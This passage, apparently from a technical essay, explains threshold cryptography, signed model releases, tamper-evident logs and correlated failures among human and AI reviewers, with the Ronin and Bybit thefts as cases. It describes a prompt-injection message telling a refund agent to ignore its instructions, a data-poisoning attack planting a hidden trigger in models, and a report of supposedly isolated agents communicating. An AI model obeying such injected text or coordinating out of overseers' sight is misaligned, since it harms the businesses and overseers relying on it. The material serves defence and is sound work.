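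The simplest version relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and one point does not. Suppose a company wants any two of three nodes to be able to recover the secret 7. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, meaning that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. A dealer picks a random slope, here 5, and draws the line 7 + 5x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and each node receives the height at its own number:

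- Node 1 gets 7 + 5 = 12.
- Node 2 gets 7 + 10 = 17, which is 0 modulo 17.
- Node 3 gets 7 + 15 = 22, which is 5.

Nodes 1 and 3 can now recover the secret. The height changes from 12 at x = 1 to 5 at x = 3, a change of −7, which is 10 modulo 17. This change covers two steps, so each step adds 5. The secret is the height at x = 0, one step back from x = 1, which is 12 − 5 = 7.

Node 1's share alone reveals nothing about the secret. It shows that the line has height 12 at x = 1, but a line through that point can have any height at x = 0. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12. If it were 1, the slope would be 11, and so on up to 16, where the slope would be −4, which is 13 modulo 17. Exactly one slope fits each of the 17 possible secrets, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 17 remain equally likely, however fast the attacker's computer is. Real systems replace 17 with an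 enormous prime number, because a 1 in 17 chance of guessing the secret is too high.

To require three shares, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, to require k shares, the dealer picks a random polynomial of degree k − 1 whose constant term is the secret.

The dealer can also replace all the shares without changing the secret. A new line, 7 + 11x, gives nodes 1, 2 and 3 the shares 1, 12 and 6. Suppose an attacker stole node 1's old share, 12, and later steals node 2's new share, also 12. The line through these two points is flat, so the attacker calculates a secret of 12 instead of 7. Shamir recommends changing the shares often, because an attacker must then collect enough shares from the same set. The nodes must erase their old shares, or an attacker could still steal enough of them to recover the secret.

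Some holders can have more shares than others. Shamir describes a company in which signing a cheque takes three shares. Each executive has one, each vice-president has two and the president has three. That may suit the company's hierarchy, but an attacker who compromises the president can sign cheques without compromising anyone else. Designers therefore have to count shares as well as holders when they set a fault budget for such a scheme.

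Secret sharing protects a key while nobody is using it. In Shamir's design, executives insert magnetic cards into a device, which rebuilds the company's signing key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key, so the device holds no secret between uses. But an attacker who alters the device beforehand can make it save a copy of the key, and can then sign cheques without any cards.

### Signing without assembling the key

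A threshold signature avoids this moment of exposure. Each holder computes part of a signature from their own share, and the parts combine into a signature that verifies like an ordinary one. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a protocol that does this for Schnorr signatures, a widely used family.

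An ordinary Schnorr signer has a secret key s and picks a fresh random number r for each message. A hash of the message and some public values gives a number c, called the challenge. The signer then publishes

z = r + c·s

together with a disguised form of r. Anyone who has the public key, which is the same disguised form of s, can check this equation without learning r or s. The formula consists only of additions and of multiplications by public numbers, so several nodes can each calculate a piece.

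In the toy example, nodes 1 and 3 can recover the secret by multiplying their shares by 10 and 8 and adding the results, which gives 10 × 12 + 8 × 5 = 160, or 7 modulo 17. The weights 10 and 8 depend only on which nodes take part, so anyone can work them out. Suppose the challenge is 3, node 1 picks the random number 6, and node 3 picks 4.

- Node 1 sends 6 + 3 × 10 × 12 = 366, which is 9.
- Node 3 sends 4 + 3 × 8 × 5 = 124, which is 5.

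The sum is 14. A single signer with the secret 7 and the random number 10 would have published 10 + 3 × 7 = 31, which is 14 modulo 17. The two nodes have made the same signature, but neither they nor the machine that added the parts held the secret.

The random numbers hide the shares, so a node must never use one twice. Connolly and colleagues warn that reuse lets an attacker recover the complete key. The full FROST protocol gives each node two random numbers per signature and combines them in a way that depends on the message and the other participants, which prevents a forgery attack on earlier schemes.

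FROST signs a message in two rounds. In the first, each node sends disguised forms of its random numbers to a coordinator. In the second, the coordinator sends the nodes the message and everyone's disguised values, each node returns its part of the signature, and the coordinator adds the parts together. An attacker who controls the coordinator and one node fewer than the threshold still cannot forge a signature.

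The attacker can cause delays, though. Every node that the coordinator selects must finish correctly, so one bad part makes the signing attempt fail. The coordinator can check each part to identify the node that sent the bad one, then try again without it. An attacker who controls the coordinator can prevent signing by refusing to run the protocol. FROST also works without a coordinator if the nodes send their messages directly to each other.

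Whether the whole key ever exists in one place also depends on how the nodes got their shares. Connolly and colleagues leave key generation outside FROST and mention two options. A trusted dealer can create the key, hand out the shares and delete the original, but an attacker on the dealer's machine before the deletion can copy the whole key. Or the nodes can run a distributed key generation protocol, which lets them produce their shares jointly without anyone ever holding the complete key.

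In the release example, a threshold signature would let the inference servers store one public key instead of four. Unlike three separate signatures, however, a FROST signature doesn't show which three nodes approved a file. The nodes should therefore also keep individually signed records of what they approved, for anyone who later investigates a bad release.

### Choosing the threshold

Let n be the number of holders, t the number who must sign, and f the number that an attacker may control. Compromised holders must not be able to approve anything by themselves, so t must be greater than f. As with quorums, the n − f honest holders must also be enough by themselves, so t can be at most n − f. Together,

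f < t ≤ n − f.

For the company's four release nodes, the choices are as follows.

| Signatures required | Compromised nodes needed to approve | Compromised nodes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 of 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 of 4 | 4 | 1 |

With a fault budget of one, requiring either two or three keys satisfies the rule. Shamir describes the choice as giving a large enough majority the power to act and a large enough minority the power to block it. A company that fears a bad release more than a late one will prefer three. Requiring three also prevents two conflicting versions from both being approved.

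Requiring all four keys is often less safe than requiring fewer, because any one holder can then stop every release, whether through malice, a broken disk or a holiday. Staff who need to ship an urgent fix will want a way around the rule, and if one person can use an emergency bypass alone, a single key is again enough to authorise a release.

### What a certificate must specify

A certificate shows that a quorum approved an action, but it is useful only if the machine interprets that action exactly as the key holders did. If the approval leaves out a detail, an attacker can substitute a different one or reuse the approval to repeat the action.

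| Missing from the certificate | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| The file's hash, because the certificate gives only the name "version A" | Store an altered model under the same name |
| The destination | Take an approval for a ten-server trial and apply it to the whole fleet |
| The current version, which the new one replaces | Hold back an approved update until the company has installed a security fix, then overwrite the fix with the older file |
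| An expiry date | Keep an approval the company never used, and install that version months later when its flaws are known |
| A single-use number | Reinstall release 17 after the company has withdrawn it and returned to 16 |

The last attack works even when the certificate specifies the current version. A certificate to replace version 16 with 17 stops applying once the servers run 17, but it applies again as soon as the company goes back to 16. A server that keeps a list of used certificates would refuse it the second time.

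An expiry date gives little protection if the attacker can set the server's clock back. A single-use number needs a record that survives restarts and restored backups, and servers that keep separate records can each accept the same number. For example, if a shop has two payment servers, each with its own list of refunds already paid, an attacker can present one refund certificate to both and collect twice. To prevent this, the shop must either name the paying server in the certificate or have both servers use a shared list.

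The key holders must also know what they are signing. A compromised coordinator could describe version A to them but send the hash of an altered model. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message, so that nobody can use them to sign arbitrary content. Each release node should therefore obtain the file, run its checks on it and compute the hash itself. For an action with no file, such as a payment, the node needs the full request in a form it can read.

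### Checking at the point of action

The component that carries out an action must check the certificate itself. Suppose the company puts a deployment gateway between the release nodes and the fleet. The gateway verifies the signatures and sends each inference server only an instruction to load a file. An attacker who controls the gateway, or who can imitate its messages, can then make the servers load a file without any of the four release keys.

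Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check of every access to every object, including during startup, recovery and maintenance, when engineers are most inclined to turn checks off. They are also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. For example, an inference server might verify model version A once and add its hash to a local list of approved files. If the company later withdraws A, the server must remove the hash from that list, or it will keep accepting a model the company no longer approves.

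A server that does its own checking needs the correct public key, a reliable clock, its current release number and a record of used certificates. An attacker who can rewrite these has already taken over the server. Schneider had the client count the votes for the same reason.

### Records that show tampering

Requiring several keys prevents an unauthorised action only while the attacker holds fewer keys than the action needs. Once the attacker has enough, the company has to find out what happened. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a strategy they call compromise recording, in which a break-in may succeed but must leave evidence. They compare it to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, so that a thief can get in only by visibly damaging the cabinet. They thought the strategy rarely suited computers, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the records of it.

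A hash chain makes such an erasure detectable. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. If an attacker alters entry 5, its hash changes, so entry 6 no longer matches. The attacker can repair entry 6, but this changes its hash too, so they must also repair every later entry. The final hash therefore depends on every entry.

An attacker who controls the machine that stores the log can recompute the entire hash chain in moments, and the new chain will be consistent. The tampering will be detectable only if someone elsewhere kept an earlier copy of the final hash and compares it with the new chain.

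Checking a chain is slow because a reader who wants to confirm one entry must process all the later ones. A Merkle tree makes this faster. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash remains. Suppose there are eight entries and an auditor wants proof that the log contains the third. The log supplies three hashes: one for entry 4, one covering entries 1 and 2, and one covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines these with the hash of the third entry and checks that the result matches the root. For a log with a million entries, the same proof needs about 20 hashes.

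The tree also allows a short proof that nobody has altered earlier entries. If the log held four entries yesterday and holds eight today, an auditor who saved yesterday's root needs one more hash, covering entries 5 to 8. Hashing the two together gives today's root only if the first four entries are unchanged.

### Certificate Transparency

The best-known system built this way logs the certificates that identify websites. Each of these certificates has a single signer, unlike the quorum certificates described above. A browser accepts a site's public key if a certification authority has signed it. An attacker who compromises one authority can obtain a certificate for someone else's site and impersonate that site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies public logs that make such certificates visible. The authority submits each new certificate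 to a log, which returns a signed timestamp. Browsers can refuse certificates that come without one. Site owners check the logs for certificates they never requested.

Laurie and colleagues state that the logs do not prevent an authority from issuing a bad certificate, but make it likely that someone will notice. Anyone who holds a signed timestamp for an entry can also check the log later by demanding proof that it contains the entry. A log that cannot provide this proof is not working correctly.

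A tamper-evident log is still vulnerable to an operator who keeps two histories. Suppose an attacker controls the log in which the company records its model releases. The attacker shows the inference servers a tree that contains the altered model and shows the training team a tree without it. Each tree has a valid root and valid proofs and grows without contradicting itself, so the servers load the altered model and the team sees nothing unusual. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this defeats their auditing methods, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

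Readers could catch the operator by comparing the roots they have received. But an attacker who controls a reader's network connection can block messages from the others, and a reader may accept a bad file long before any comparison. A speaker at an event of the cryptographers' association IACR warned that such comparisons do not protect against a compromised system, and proposed independent witnesses instead.

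A witness is a separate organisation that remembers the last root it saw from each log. The specification *tlog cosignature* requires it to verify that a new tree extends the old one before signing the new root. The reader accepts a root only if a quorum of witnesses has signed it, so an operator who wants to keep two histories must persuade a quorum to sign each of them. With four witnesses and a quorum of three, any two quorums share at least two witnesses. If only one witness is compromised, at least one of those shared witnesses is honest and will not sign both histories. Witnesses don't have to understand the entries or judge whether a release is good, so running one takes little work.

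The reader's software has to count the witnesses and logs correctly. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, describes a counting error in sigstore-go, a library that verifies software signatures. Users could require evidence from more than one log, but the library did not check that the evidence came from different logs, so one compromised log could supply all of it. Version 1.2.0 fixed the error. An inference server with the same error would count three signatures from one release node as if they came from three nodes.

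### Signed releases and swapped weights

A trained model is stored as weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) includes the weights, the training data and the infrastructure for training and running models among the things an operator must protect from tampering. An attacker who can write to the company's file storage might replace the approved weights. The release certificate defeats this swap because each inference server hashes the file and finds that it does not match the certificate.

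A server should load the same bytes that it hashed. If it hashes the file on shared storage and then reads it again to load it, the attacker can swap the file between the two reads. A large model usually consists of many files, and the certificate should cover all of them. It should also cover the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers a model processes, and the standing instructions that accompany every request, because changing either can alter the model's behaviour without touching the weights. The company can arrange the files as leaves of a Merkle tree and have the release nodes sign the root. A server that loads only one portion of the weights can then verify that portion without downloading the rest.

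A public or shared log adds protection when an attacker has enough keys to sign. *Sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency*, a 2025 talk at the open-source software conference FOSDEM, considers an attacker who controls the signing key, the distribution system and the log server, and sends a malicious update to a few chosen users. Such an attack may go unnoticed for a long time because everyone else receives the normal version. If the users' software accepts only updates that appear in a witnessed log, the attacker has to leave an entry where the real developers can find it. The speaker presents this as a way to detect attacks and treats recovery as a separate problem. Sigsum records only a signed checksum, according to slides on a project site at the Swedish university KTH, so a company could log its model releases without publishing the weights.

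Someone has to check the log. The training team could run a program that compares each new entry with the team's own releases and raises an alarm if an entry doesn't match any of them. Until that alarm goes off, the fleet may be running the altered model. The company could shorten this period by making servers wait an hour after a release is logged before installing it, though this would also delay urgent fixes.

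None of these measures detects a fault that was in the model before the release nodes received it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical operation in which foreign agents learn how a company filters its training data, then fill public code repositories with poisoned examples that pass the filter. The company trains the model itself and signs the right file, so every hash matches. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Only the nodes' own tests could stop such a model. Banerjee and Aarne also call for auditable records of a model's training data, which would at least help investigators trace the poisoned data afterwards.

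### Knowing who acted and requiring others to agree

A signature from one node provides attribution by linking an action to whoever controls a particular key. Joint authorisation requires several parties to approve an action before it can happen. Agent systems often provide attribution, but a design Google published in August 2026 shows why attribution alone cannot stop a bad action.

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads requests, calculates refunds and writes them to a database. An attacker with a $149 order sends a message telling the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $10,000. Saboo and Dong assume that such messages will sometimes work, and place three protections outside the language model. The agent signs every change to the database, a sealed environment without network access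 runs any code the agent writes, and a gateway checks requests against fixed rules.

In Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust*, a database verifies an AI agent's signature before it accepts a refund, and a background audit repeats the check later. This ties each change to the agent's signing identity. If someone breaks into the database and changes a $149 refund to $10,000, the signature no longer matches and the audit raises an alert.

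The signature doesn't help if the attacker has persuaded the agent to request a $10,000 refund. The agent signs the request with its own key, the database accepts the signature, and the audit shows nothing wrong. Saboo and Dong recommend keeping the key in tamper-resistant hardware that never releases it. This prevents the attacker from copying the key, but the agent can still use the hardware to sign any request it decides to make.

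The gateway blocks this refund by applying a limit that the agent cannot override. The demonstration uses a crude version of the rule, which rejects any update to the orders table whose text does not contain "149.00". It would allow a refund of $9,149.00, which contains those characters, and block a correct refund of $80.00. A real check would look up the order's price in a record the agent cannot change, then compare the price and the refund as numbers.

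The published audit function also checks each row separately, so it would detect an altered refund but miss a deleted or duplicated row. A hash chain or Merkle tree over the whole ledger would reveal the deletion, and a single-use number in each refund would reveal the duplicate. For local testing, the demonstration replaces the hardware key with a secret shared by the agent and the database guard. Like the authentication codes in Castro and Liskov's system, a signature made with this secret cannot prove to an outsider which of the two made it. The production design avoids this problem by using separate keys for signing and verifying.

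In the published code, the database guard verifies only the agent's signature. Unless the network blocks every route around the gateway, a refund could reach the database without facing any limit. To close this gap, the shop could give the gateway its own key and have the database require both signatures, the order number, the amount and a single-use number on each refund. An attacker who had manipulated the agent would then also need to compromise the gateway.

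The choice of the second signer matters as much as the number of signatures. In a workshop on agents that make charity donations, Google presents a payment protocol that uses "mandates", signed credentials that prove what a user consented to. A mandate can stop an agent from spending a donor's money without permission, but it would not protect the shop, because the customer who wrote the malicious message would consent to a $10,000 refund.

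## Whether the nodes fail for separate reasons

Suppose all four release nodes in the running example use the same operating system, and an attacker finds a flaw that gives full control of any machine running it. The attacker breaks into one node, repeats the steps on the others, and within an hour holds enough keys to release anything. A common cause is a single fault that makes several nodes fail together, such as a bug they share, a data source they all read, or an administrator who can log in to all of them.

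### What has to be independent

The proofs behind Byzantine protocols hold even when one attacker directs all the compromised nodes. The quorum argument depends only on how many nodes are compromised, regardless of how it happened.

Independence matters when the company chooses f. It may decide that tolerating one compromised node is enough because each node has a 1% chance of being compromised within the year, so two will rarely be compromised together. That reasoning multiplies the probabilities, which is valid only if one node's compromise makes another's no more likely. The company needs only an acceptably small chance that more than f nodes are compromised at once, which is a somewhat weaker condition than independence. A shared weakness does not harm the guarantee if it affects no more than f nodes, and a weakness that affects all of them is tolerable if it is rare enough.

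Accidental failures are often nearly independent, since two disks seldom wear out on the same day. But as Obelheiro, Bessani and colleagues (2006) point out in *How Practical are Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems?*, an attack that works on one of several identical replicas works on all of them. An attacker may need months to find the first flaw but only minutes to use it again.

### How a common cause limits voting

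Suppose five nodes vote on a result and the majority wins. Each node gives a wrong answer with probability 5%, independently of the others, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree. The majority is wrong if three, four or five nodes fail:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%.

Voting has made an error about 43 times less likely. Now add a 1% chance of a common cause that makes all five nodes fail. In the other 99% of cases they fail independently as before, so the majority is wrong with probability

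0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 1.1%.

The common cause occurs one-fifth as often as an ordinary failure of one node, but it causes about nine-tenths of the wrong majorities. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of nodes.

| Nodes | Wrong majority, independent failures only | Wrong majority, with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.725% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.11% |
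| 7 | 0.019% | 1.02% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 1.003% |

Going from five nodes to nine makes the independent figure 35 times smaller but barely changes the figure that includes the common cause. Adding nodes cannot bring that second figure below 1%, because the common cause makes every node fail. Halving the chance of the common cause would reduce it far more than doubling the number of nodes.

Adding the common cause also raised each node's overall failure rate from 5% to 5.95%, which makes the comparison slightly unfair. This explains very little of the difference, because the five-node figure only falls to 1.06% when the overall rate is held at 5%.

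The release example is just as sensitive to a shared flaw. With p at 1%, the four-node design had about a 0.06% chance a year of losing its guarantee. A shared flaw with a 0.1% chance of being exploited would raise that to 0.16%.

### Programs written separately

If identical software is the common cause, one remedy is to have several teams write the program independently and choose the output by a vote among the versions. Engineers call this N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. Its advocates hoped that different teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

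Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, but they could consult any reference book. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, so that they would not filter out the same faults from every version.

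Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on one million further random tests. They compared each program's output with that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted a test as a failure if any of the 241 results differed. Six programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 tests with multiple failures. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above that, far more than Knight and Leveson needed to reject the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

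Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests, and version 20, from Irvine, failed all of those tests too. By chance, the two would have failed together less than once. A majority vote among these two and version 4, which never failed, would have failed on the same 323 tests because two of the three versions were wrong. The vote would therefore have been no more reliable than version 8 alone.

Larger groups would have done better. Since no more than eight programs failed on any one test, a majority vote among all 27 would have been right on all one million tests. Few projects could pay for 27 versions, though, and a group of three may well include two programs that fail on the same tests.

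The shared mistakes came from the problem itself. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which holds in exact arithmetic but not near the limits of a computer's precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two angles that indicate it. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program, and in the preliminary analysis every common fault appeared in programs from both universities. The programmer with the most experience of real-time systems shared several faults with other students.

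Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize their result. They tested one application, the programs were no longer than about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little experience outside their degrees. They concluded only that using separate versions may improve reliability less than it would if the versions failed independently. Some advocates of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses the critics of misdescribing it.

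A company cannot easily test whether its own versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need. To show that two versions fail together less than once in a billion runs, an engineer would need billions of runs.

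These experiments all concern accidental failures, and an attacker makes shared faults more dangerous. In the Knight and Leveson experiment, random tests hit a shared fault about once in 800 tries, but an attacker who knows about the fault can trigger it every time by submitting the right input. For security, the existence of a shared fault matters more than how often ordinary use would trigger it.

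### Language models that miss the same questions

Companies now use language models as reviewers, but even models from different developers can all fail on the same problem. In the preprint *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) collected answers from 67 models from 21 providers to 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%.

A majority vote can only return an answer that some model gave. All 67 models got those 17 problems wrong, so any vote among them would have been wrong at least 5.2% of the time. The same limit applies to a program that picks the most suitable model for each question. With perfect picks, it would have been right on 94.8% of the problems, compared with 83.6% for the best single model.

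Researchers usually judge the diversity of a group by the correlation between the errors of each pair of models. When Chen used all the pairwise correlations to predict how often all the models fail together, he got 2.3%, less than half the rate he observed. The prediction was exact for pairs but fell further short as the group grew, and a simpler version of it was too low by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67 models.

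Pairwise figures can't settle the question even in principle. Take three models, each wrong on half of all questions, with every pair wrong together on a quarter of them. Two different arrangements fit this description:

- A quarter of the questions defeat all three models, and each remaining quarter defeats a different single model.
- A quarter of the questions defeat nobody, and each remaining quarter defeats a different pair.

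Every pair of models has the same failure pattern in both cases, but all three models fail together on 25% of the questions in one case and on none in the other. Finding the joint failure rate therefore requires measuring it directly.

Chen explains the excess with the same kind of model as the calculation above. With probability π a question is so hard that every model fails, and otherwise each model fails independently with probability a. The chance that all m models fail is then

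π + (1 − π)aᵐ.

As m grows, the second term vanishes and π remains. In the five-node example, π was the 1% common cause.

His 5.2% figure rests on only 17 failures, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. In a test of 63 programming problems, all 18 models failed the same 5. Question format also mattered a great deal. Chen gave models the same 79 graduate-level science questions in two formats. With multiple-choice options, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers, they all got the same 10 questions wrong, according to a panel of five models that graded them. Multiple choice lets models guess, and with dozens of models, at least one usually guesses correctly.

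The 5.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often a group of models would approve a bad release. An approval is a yes-or-no choice, so a lucky guess is even easier than on a multiple-choice test. But reviewers who wrongly accept a file also all cast the same vote, whereas models that fail on an open question may give different wrong answers and leave the vote without a majority.

Adding models did not reliably improve accuracy, either. Chen compared the majority answer with the best member's answer in all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. The majority was less accurate on average, by 10 percentage points on a hard set of questions and 2 on an easier one, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. When he compared models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points in one set of tests. On mathematics problems,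 where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant.

Reviewers can also lose their independence by influencing one another while the system is running. Knight and Leveson could tell their students not to talk to one another, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had been communicating.

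### Counting the faults that reach a quorum

The release company will seldom know how likely its nodes are to fail from a common cause, but it can often list what they depend on. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, a September 2026 preprint by He and Yu, who also described the honest quorum problem, derives a measure from such a list called the structural epistemic cut. This is the smallest number of upstream faults that together reach enough reviewers to approve an action. A fault reaches a reviewer if it lies anywhere upstream of the information that reviewer used.

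Suppose five AI reviewers decide whether to delete a copy of a database, and three approvals are enough. Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 all consult one monitoring feed, which shows how many queries the copy is serving. Reviewers 4 and 5 each use a separate source. If the feed is out of date and shows no queries, reviewers 1, 2 and 3 may all approve the deletion. One fault is then enough to authorise it, so the cut is 1 even though there are five reviewers.

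If only reviewers 1 and 2 used the feed, a fault in it would affect both, and a second fault would have to affect a third reviewer. The cut would be 2. With five separate sources, it would be 3. That is the highest value possible under this rule, because He and Yu always count an error by one reviewer alone as a possible fault.

He and Yu prove that adding reviewers cannot repair a cut of 1 while the number of required approvals stays the same. Let m be that number, and let C be a smallest set of faults that reaches m reviewers in the original group.

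1. Add any number of reviewers, leaving the original ones with the same sources as before.
2. The faults in C still reach the same m reviewers.
3. Those m reviewers can still approve the action, because the rule still asks for m approvals.
4. So C is still enough, and the smallest sufficient set in the larger group cannot be bigger than C.

Adding reviewers may lower the cut. If two of the five reviewers use the feed and the cut is 2, adding a sixth who also uses it means the feed can reach three reviewers, and the cut falls to 1.

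Raising the threshold can help. If the company requires four approvals in the original example, a compromised feed gives the attacker three and the attacker needs one more fault, so the cut rises to 2. Requiring all five raises the cut to 3, but then any one reviewer can block every action. If all five reviewers read the same feed, the cut is 1 at any threshold. The most reliable fix is to give some reviewers evidence that does not come from the feed.

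He and Yu propose a controller that calculates the cut after the reviewers vote, using records of what each one actually consulted. If the reviewers approve an action but the cut is too low, the controller blocks the action until a differently arranged group votes again.

### Different models or different evidence

Many designers would try to make reviewers independent by using models from different developers. He and Yu compared that with giving each reviewer separate evidence, using four arrangements of three reviewers. They introduced one fault in every run. It fed false evidence to all three reviewers when they shared evidence, and to only one when their evidence was separate. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that the group approved.

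| Models | Evidence | Cut with 2 of 3 approvals | Unsafe approvals, 2 of 3 | Cut with 3 of 3 approvals | Unsafe approvals, 3 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Shared | 1 | 97.3% | 1 | 74.4% |
| Different | Shared | 1 | 96.8% | 1 | 72.7% |
| Same | Separate | 2 | 6.7% | 3 | 0.1% |
| Different | Separate | 2 | 6.7% | 3 | 0.1% |

The experiment used simulated reviewers and no language models. Each reviewer failed at random with a probability that He and Yu had set. If each of three reviewers accepts false evidence with probability 90%, at least two accept it 97.2% of the time and all three do so 72.9% of the time. These calculated figures are close to those in the first row. The experiment confirms that the software follows the formulas, but it does not measure how often real models would believe a false feed.

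The comparison between same and different models is weaker still. He and Yu left faults in a shared model out of these four cases, so using different models could not have helped here. They acknowledge that a fault common to one family of models would affect all three reviewers in the third row. Chen's measurements suggest that such faults exist and sometimes extend across families.

He and Yu have prepared 120 tasks, with content fixed in advance, for others to use in testing how real models behave. In one task, a monitoring service reports that a database copy is idle, but the copy's network traffic and transaction log both show active users. It is not yet known whether reviewers who see only the monitoring report will approve deleting the copy.

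The cut also depends on how thoroughly someone has listed the causes. He and Yu give the example of two reviewers who must both approve and who use different data services. The cut appears to be 2, but it is 1 if both services read from the same database. Discovering another shared source can only lower the cut or leave it unchanged, so a first estimate tends to be too high. He and Yu recommend treating unknown sources as shared, and warn that an attacker could forge the records of where evidence came from.

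Even a correct cut of 3 doesn't measure how likely the group is to be safe. In the third row of the table, the cut is 2, but the group still approved 6.7% of the unsafe actions after a single evidence fault, because a second reviewer sometimes made a mistake independently of that fault. The policy may also be wrong, or the situation may change between the vote and the action.

### Ronin: five signatures through one company

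Two cryptocurrency thefts show what a low cut can cost when the keys themselves are sound. The Ronin network, which serves the online game Axie Infinity, had a bridge that held customers' money while they used it on the network. Nine validator nodes guarded the bridge, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. On 23 March 2022 an attacker forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar-backed currency.

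Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains where the five signatures came from. Four of the nine validators belonged to Sky Mavis, the company behind the network, so anyone who controlled its systems needed only one more signature. The fifth came from a validator run by a separate organisation, Axie DAO, which in November 2021 had allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf to help with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Three months later, an attacker inside Sky Mavis's systems used it to obtain Axie DAO's signature.

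According to Ronin's later account, *Back to Building*, attackers regularly sent Sky Mavis employees targeted phishing messages, and the break-in began when one employee fell for them. The attackers used that employee's access to reach the validators. Nominally, they had to compromise five of the nine nodes, but in He and Yu's terms the cut was 1, because access to Sky Mavis's systems gave access to five validators. A list of validators and their owners would have given a cut of 2, because it would not have included the old permission.

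Sky Mavis had no system for monitoring large withdrawals, and learned of the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

Ronin first raised the requirement from five of nine signatures to eight. The same attacker would have been three signatures short under that rule, but two offline validators would be enough to stop every withdrawal. Sky Mavis had originally chosen five because some validators had trouble keeping up with the network.

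Ronin's notice also attributes the attack to the small number of validators, and Sky Mavis planned to grow from nine to 21 within three months and eventually to more than 100. But the notice's own account suggests that who controlled the validators mattered more. If five approvals were still enough, a hundred extra validators would not have stopped this attack. Adding validators and requiring more approvals does help, provided the new validators belong to people whose systems Sky Mavis cannot access.

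### Bybit: separate signers and one display

An attacker robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without needing to steal the signers' keys. On 21 February 2025, staff were making a routine transfer from a cold wallet, an account kept apart from daily business, to one used every day. Bybit (2025) reported the same day that an attack had masked the signing interface and taken control of the cold wallet, causing a loss of more than $1.5 billion.

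The wallet needed three signatures. The signers prepared and reviewed their transfers in a web application from another company, Safe. Six days later, Bybit said in a statement that, according to its investigators' preliminary findings, the attacker had obtained a Safe developer's credentials, altered the application and deceived the signers. The investigators found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. They found the malicious code on every machine the signers had used for the transaction, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*.

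Each signer presumably saw the transfer they expected, while the data that reached their key was a request to hand over the wallet. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* cites a similar description from Bybit's chief executive. All three signatures were genuine. The signers had separate keys but only one source of information about what they were signing, so the cut was again 1. A fourth or fifth signer using the same application would probably have signed too.

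In principle, the signers had a second source, because a hardware wallet, the small device that holds a signer's key, can show the transaction on its own screen. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, conclude that the signers approved the request without checking its contents carefully. They explain that this was an easy mistake because the genuine and altered requests looked much alike, and the part that mattered appeared as a long string of characters that people cannot read. Some devices could not display the details at all.

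Rivas and colleagues suggest two changes that would have supported the signers' judgement. Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that permits only ordinary transfers, which a device can display in plain terms. It could also have run its own service to compare each transaction with a fixed policy before it went out. The release company's approvers would be exposed in the same way if they all relied on one tool to describe new versions.

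### What to vary, and what it costs

Obelheiro and colleagues list the parts of a system that can differ between replicas, including the application, the administrators, the location, the operating system, and ready-made components such as databases, compilers and code libraries. A version of this list for the release nodes, with the lessons of the two thefts added, might look like this.

| What all four nodes share | One fault that reaches them all | How to separate it |
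|---|---|---|
| An administrator or login system | A stolen credential | Give each node its own administrator and its own login |
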